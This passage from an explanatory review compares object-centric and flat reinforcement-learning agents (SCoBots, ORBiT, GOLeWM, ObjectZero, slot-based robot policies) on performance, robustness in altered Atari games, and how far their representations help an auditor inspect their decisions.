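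Setting a feature to zero was informative in OpenVLA, made little difference in the backbone and severely disrupted the action expert. Intervening on features chosen for one task harmed other tasks about as much, which suggests that these features control movement in general. Jin and colleagues say the meaning of individual features remains unclear. In two tasks, amplifying a single feature made the robot lift a bowl 6 to 7 centimetres higher and still finish the job. One of the two features came from the ranking and the other from the random sample.

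## What the structure costs in performance and generality

Analysts can already interpret parts of a flat network, so a developer who wants an auditable agent doesn't have to use an object-centric architecture. Whether one is worth using depends partly on how much it reduces performance and the range of tasks the agent can handle. In some studies, researchers give the agent a nearly perfect list of objects. In others, the agent must use objects that a network has learned to find in the image, which is much harder, so the two sets of scores need separate treatment.

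### Scores with the objects given

Researchers compare agents across games by rescaling each score so that random play is 0 and a reference human is 1:

human-normalized score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

In Pong, for example, random play scores about −21 and the human player in the SCoBots study scored 14.6. A SCoBot that averaged 17.2 therefore has a human-normalized score of (17.2 + 21) / (14.6 + 21) = 1.07.

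SCoBots, which choose actions based on named objects and relations, did at least as well as a standard convolutional agent on all nine Atari games that Delfosse and colleagues tested, and slightly better on five (Asterix, Boxing, Kangaroo, Seaquest and Tennis). Their training took 7.5 hours on average, compared with 10.8 for the convolutional agent, because a program read the objects from the game's memory.

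The comparison was not quite even, because people had removed features they considered unimportant from the SCoBots' input and had written extra rewards for some games, while the flat agents got no such help. In Skiing, both the flat agents and the SCoBots without this guidance did worse than random play. Training was also short, at 20 million frames. Flat agents that Blüml and colleagues trained for 200 million frames typically scored about 13,500 in Kangaroo, compared with 4,050 for the guided SCoBot. The guided SCoBot was at least climbing to the joey, the game's intended goal, but its parity with flat agents after short training doesn't show that its score would keep up after long training.

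A correct list of objects can make an agent perform worse. In *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) trained five kinds of agent on 13 Atari games for 40 million frames. One saw only pixels and scored 0.69. The other four received a list of objects with their types, positions and velocities. Each combined either a simple network or a transformer with one of two ways of representing the positions.

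| Positions and velocities | Simple network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Measured on the screen | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Measured from an anchor object | 0.77 | 1.10 |

These scores are averages that leave out the best and worst quarters of the runs. With ordinary screen positions, both object-based agents did worse than the agent that worked from pixels. The anchor about doubled the transformer's score, although the transformer received the same objects with and without it.

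### Measuring from an anchor

The anchor is one object that the designer selects, usually the player's own figure. The agent then receives every position and velocity relative to it:

pᵢ′ = R(pᵢ − pₐ)

vᵢ′ = R(vᵢ − vₐ)

Here pᵢ and vᵢ are the position and velocity of object i, and pₐ and vₐ are those of the anchor. R rotates the scene so that the anchor always faces the same way. Atari figures have no meaningful direction, so in those games the agent receives the unrotated differences.

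In Asterix, the player moves along horizontal lanes and collects objects such as cauldrons. If the player is at (40, 80) and a cauldron is at (60, 80), the difference is (20, 0), so the cauldron is 20 pixels to the right. The difference is the same in another lane if the player is at (90, 120) and the cauldron is at (110, 120). A network that receives screen positions gets different numbers in the two lanes and has to learn to go right in each of them. With the player as an anchor, the network receives (20, 0) both times and has to learn this only once.

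The relations between other objects survive the change, because the anchor's position cancels out:

(pᵢ − pₐ) − (pⱼ − pₐ) = pᵢ − pⱼ

The agent loses the anchor's position on the screen unless it can be inferred from a fixed object in the list. Derstroff and colleagues suspect that this explains the transformer's lower score in Pong, where it averaged 18 with screen positions and 13 with positions relative to the anchor.

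The researchers built a simple chasing game called Tag to test how much the choice of anchor matters. With the player as anchor, the transformer caught its target 22.4 times in 500 steps, compared with 1.8 using ordinary positions. Anchoring to the target worked almost as well (20.7), but anchoring to an irrelevant moving object (0.7) or a fixed landmark (1.4) did not. Shifting the whole scene leaves the agent's input unchanged even with the landmark as anchor, so that property alone can't explain the gain. The input also has to describe what the decision depends on, which in Tag is the target's position relative to the player.

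The effect was even larger in simulated table football, where each agent controls four rods and the ball served as the anchor. The transformer with the anchor, which Derstroff and colleagues call ORBiT, conceded 73 of 50,000 goals to the same transformer with ordinary positions. It conceded 330 to a simple network that received the positions of the ball and rods.

The anchor guarantees that if every object moves by the same amount, the agent receives exactly the same input and so chooses between its actions with the same probabilities. An auditor can rely on this without running a test, provided that the detector locates the shifted objects correctly. When Derstroff and colleagues shifted the picture within the frame, ORBiT played as before, while the transformer with ordinary positions lost 50 percent of its performance and the pixel agent lost 88 percent.

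However, ORBiT chooses actions with a three-layer transformer. An auditor can read the transformer's inputs but not how it chooses an action, so ORBiT's average score of 1.10 doesn't show that a readable agent could play this well. Results also varied widely between games. ORBiT's mean score was higher than the pixel agent's in four of the 13 games (Asterix, Breakout, Gopher and Tennis), about the same in Freeway and lower in the other eight. In Asterix it averaged 213,542 against the pixel agent's 2,800, but in Amidar it averaged 195 against 578.

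### Scores with learned objects

The strongest result for learned objects comes from GOLeWM, the planning agent whose slots also contained information about other objects. Donninelli and Panizon tested it on four simulated tasks in which it had to reach a situation shown in a goal image. It learned from recorded movements rather than rewards.

| Method | Two rooms | Robot arm reaching | PushT | Moving a cube | Mean |
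|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best published score on each task | 100.0% | 84.0% | 89.0% | 86.0% | – |
| GOLeWM, planning with slots | 99.8% | 83.6% | 96.1% | 92.0% | 92.9% |
| GOLeWM, planning with one vector for the scene | 89.8% | 83.0% | 88.1% | 71.3% | 83.1% |
| Slots trained by reconstructing the image | 99.8% | 84.7% | 81.0% | 63.9% | 82.3% |

The four published methods, which don't use slots, averaged between 79.5 and 86.1 percent. Slots did not lower GOLeWM's overall performance, and they helped most in the two tasks where the agent has to move an object. But slots trained in the more common way, by reconstructing the image, did no better than the published methods, so the gain also depends on how the slots are trained.

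GOLeWM's training includes a term that encourages each slot to represent the same kind of content across images. Without this term, the masks overlapped more and separated the objects less clearly from the background, but success on PushT hardly changed (97.0 percent compared with 98.3). Each figure comes from a single training run, so the difference could be chance. A developer who tunes such an agent only for success has little reason to keep the term, even though it makes the masks easier for an auditor to use.

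ObjectZero allows a closer comparison with a flat agent because it was built from one. In *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and Panov (2026) started from EfficientZeroV2, a flat agent that tries out sequences of actions in a learned model before it acts. They replaced its convolutional networks with a slot model and graph networks, and kept most of the other settings. In one task, a robot finger has to touch a target without touching other objects first, and in the other, a robot arm has to lift a block. ObjectZero did better than earlier object-centric agents in both tasks, though only slightly better than one of them in block lifting. It performed about as well as EfficientZeroV2, so the object structure had little effect on performance.

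Learned slots can also make training unstable. *When Object-Centric World Models Meet Policy Learning* (2025) describes an agent whose slots changed meaning when several objects interacted, and the policy had trouble learning from them. It identifies this shift as a main cause of the instability. The shift would also be a problem for an auditor, because the moments when objects touch or collide are often the ones that matter most. According to *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026), agents can sometimes compensate for poor slots, but they usually learn more slowly and end up with lower scores.

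In robotics, slots have sometimes brought clear gains. *More Structure, Not More Capacity* trained a simulated arm on 1,000 demonstrations to pick up a cube and carry it to a target, then tested it on cube and target positions it had not seen in training. The arm succeeded in 55.0 percent of attempts with slots from a frozen vision network, 32.6 percent with one feature vector per camera, and 31.7 percent with a grid of image patches. The policy was otherwise the same.

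All three versions also received the target's location from the simulator. Without it, the version with slots succeeded only 31.0 percent of the time, so knowing the location improved success about as much as having slots did. With more exact camera data and sharper images, success rose to 68.7 percent.

*Spotlighting Task-Relevant Features* (2026) compared how well similar representations performed when researchers added distracting objects or changed the textures and lighting. Policies with slots matched or beat the best alternatives in every environment. All these robots learned from demonstrations, so slots may not help as much in reinforcement learning, where the agent has to discover good actions.

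Learned object representations can therefore match or beat flat ones, at least in scenes with a few clearly separate objects. None of these studies measured what an auditor gained. Learned object representations can also perform much worse than given ones, as Grandien and colleagues found in Boxing.

### Simplified games

An agent that relies on the right objects for the right reasons should have no trouble when its game gets easier. Blüml and colleagues tested this with HackAtari, their collection of altered Atari games. A low score in a harder version may only mean that the game is too hard for the agent, but difficulty can't explain a failure in a version that people find easier.

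An online study tested which versions people find easier, using 15 games and one variation of each. Each person practised a game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, then played the variation for 15. Scores rose on the variation in 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where police cars constantly chase the player, and clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze had changed. Even there, people's scores fell less than the flat agents' did.

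People had an advantage in this comparison because they could keep learning during their 15 minutes with the variation, while the agents' networks stayed frozen. The agents' failures still matter, because an auditor usually has to judge a frozen agent.

Blüml and colleagues measured how much each score changed after subtracting what random play would earn:

change = [(variation − random in variation) − (original − random in original)] / |original − random in original|

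A result of −100 percent means the agent plays no better than random. In Pong, a flat agent trained with PPO scored 18 in the ordinary game and −15 against the lazy opponent. If random play scores −21 in both, the agent's margin over random fell from 39 points to 6, a change of −85 percent.

The table shows typical scores before and after five changes. The IMPALA agent is a flat agent trained with IMPALA, a system that collects experience from many copies of a game at once. The last column shows one of the agents with masked images, whose input shows moving objects only as white boxes.

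| Game and change | Flat agent, PPO | Flat agent, IMPALA | White boxes, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, player coloured red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | 96 → 96 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball coloured red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 259 → 256 |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 33 → 0 |
| Frostbite, ice floes lined up and still | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 290 → 4 |
| Bank Heist, two police cars | 1,062 → 0 | 388 → 0 | 1,192 → 0 |

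The colour changes ruined the PPO agent's play but had almost no effect on the agent with white boxes, which can't see colour. But the white boxes didn't help when the researchers changed how the game worked. The agent never got the chicken across the road in Freeway when every car was standing still.

SCoBots were the most robust of the agents tested. Their overall human-normalized score fell by only about 20 percent, and their scores fell by less than 30 percent in nine of the 15 games from the human study. It is hard to tell which part of the design is responsible, because SCoBots differ from flat agents in their object list, their hand-written relations and their decision tree. Objects alone were not enough, since every object-centric design Blüml and colleagues tested lost much of its score on most changes to how a game worked.

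IMPALA shows that a flat agent can also do well on average. Its overall score stayed above human level even in the altered games, although it lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games from the human study. Both results are possible because its original score was so high. For example, an agent that scores three times the human level and loses 60 percent of its score still scores 1.2 times the human level. Blüml and colleagues suggest that IMPALA's method of collecting and weighting experience may help, but they did not test this.

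Testing only one variation can also mislead an auditor. In Freeway, IMPALA scored 35 when the cars stopped on the road but 11 when they stopped at the edge, while the flat PPO agent scored 8 with the cars on the road and 39 with them at the edge. An auditor who tried only one version would have approved one agent and missed its weakness.

Derstroff and colleagues tested one HackAtari variation for each of ten games and got a much more favourable result for flat agents. Their pixel agent lost 7 percent of its performance and ORBiT lost 4 percent, while the transformer with ordinary positions lost 30 percent and the simple network with ordinary positions lost 62 percent. But these percentages average only the middle half of the results, which leaves out the worst failures. In a new Ms. Pac-Man maze, ORBiT's mean score fell from 2,449 to 214, and the pixel agent's fell from 3,907 to 466.

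Derstroff and colleagues' results for Pong also differ from earlier ones. When they hid the opponent, the pixel agent still averaged 17, the agents with ordinary object positions dropped to about −20, and those with an anchor played as before. The flat agents that Delfosse and colleagues tested had fallen to about the level of random play. The pixel agents in the two studies probably learned to rely on different cues, perhaps because they were trained differently. An audit of one trained agent may therefore not apply to another of the same design. Derstroff and colleagues also didn't try the lazy opponent, which had hurt the agents with masked images much more than the hidden opponent had.

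Together, the tests suggest that structure removes shortcuts that depend on information the agent doesn't receive. For example, an agent can't rely on colours if it never receives them, or on where the whole scene sits on the screen if it has an anchor. But an auditor still has to look for shortcuts that involve the objects themselves, such as following the opponent's paddle or expecting every car to move.

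### What a list of objects leaves out

A flat network can learn many different games from the same kind of input without expert knowledge, but object-based agents usually need a designer to make choices for each task. SCoBots depend on hand-written relation functions and often on hand-picked features. In ORBiT, the designer must choose an anchor object that the agent can locate at every step. If the anchor is hidden or there is no obvious candidate, the designer needs another solution.

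Some important parts of a game are not objects with a position and a size. In Ms. Pac-Man, the player has to navigate a maze, and Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge that SCoBots' concepts don't cover this. An agent that has memorized walls missing from its object list would fail in a new maze. But the pixel agent also failed, even though its input included the new walls, so including the walls in the input isn't enough.

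Fluids are even harder to represent as a list of objects. A puddle can spread, split and merge, so it has no fixed number of parts, and a single position describes it poorly. A designer could represent the water as 1,000 particles, but that gives 499,500 pairs, and an auditor would learn little from the relation between any two of them.

Slot-based agents can also have trouble with objects they can't see. *More Structure, Not More Capacity* used the same slot-based design to train a robot arm to stack one cube on another, and the arm succeeded in only 5.3 percent of attempts. In 72 percent of the test episodes, it never grasped the cube. As the arm came close, it hid the cube from one of the cameras, and the slots had no memory of where the cube had been. GOLeWM's slots have no such memory either, and Donninelli and Panizon leave hidden objects and changing numbers of objects to future work.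 Nishimoto and Matsubara report that STICA is limited when the agent sees only part of the scene, including in first-person views.

Giving the slots a memory would help with hidden objects, but the auditor couldn't check the slots for those objects against the current image. If a slot represents a cube behind the arm, the auditor would have to compare it with the simulator's true state or with the view from a second camera.

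Computation also rises quickly with the number of objects. A graph network that connects every pair of objects does about four times as much work when their number doubles. Vakhitov and colleagues expect this to slow ObjectZero down in scenes with many objects, and they consider the difficulty of separating realistic scenes into objects a major barrier to real-world use. ORBiT's input grows only in proportion to the number of objects, but its transformer still computes an attention weight for every pair. SCoBots usually trained faster than flat agents, but in games with many objects, such as Kangaroo, unguided SCoBots were slower because they computed so many relations.

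### What leading agents use

No leading general-purpose or robot agent of 2025 or 2026 is publicly described as being built this way. General-purpose models typically turn text and images into sequences of tokens, which a transformer processes without a separate slot for each object. The robot policy π₀.₅ is built on such a model, which has three billion parameters according to *AnySlot* (2026).

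*Closing the Loop in Humanoid VLA* (2026) makes the same observation about general-purpose robot policies, which usually leave the state of objects implicit in their visual and language features, where it is hard to inspect. Its system for humanoid robots adds a token for each important object, such as the item to pick up and the place to put it. These tokens persist while the robot walks and grasps, and a separate checking step uses the same object records to verify positions.

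Several other research prototypes add objects to robot policies:

- *OA-WAM* (2026) uses existing vision models to name and track the objects, and gives each one a slot.
- *SlotVLA* (2025) replaces a large number of image patches with a few slots for objects and a few for relations.
- *STORM* (2026) takes the nouns in the robot's instructions and uses them to guide what its slots represent.

These prototypes show that developers can combine object representations with large pretrained models, but the objects may only partly determine the action. The OA-WAM policy, for instance, also receives an encoding of the whole camera image, so an auditor who read only its slots could miss anything the policy took directly from the image. The vision models choose which objects get slots at the start of each episode, based on the instruction and the first view. If a person then reached into the scene,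 the policy might react to the person's hand even though no slot represented it.
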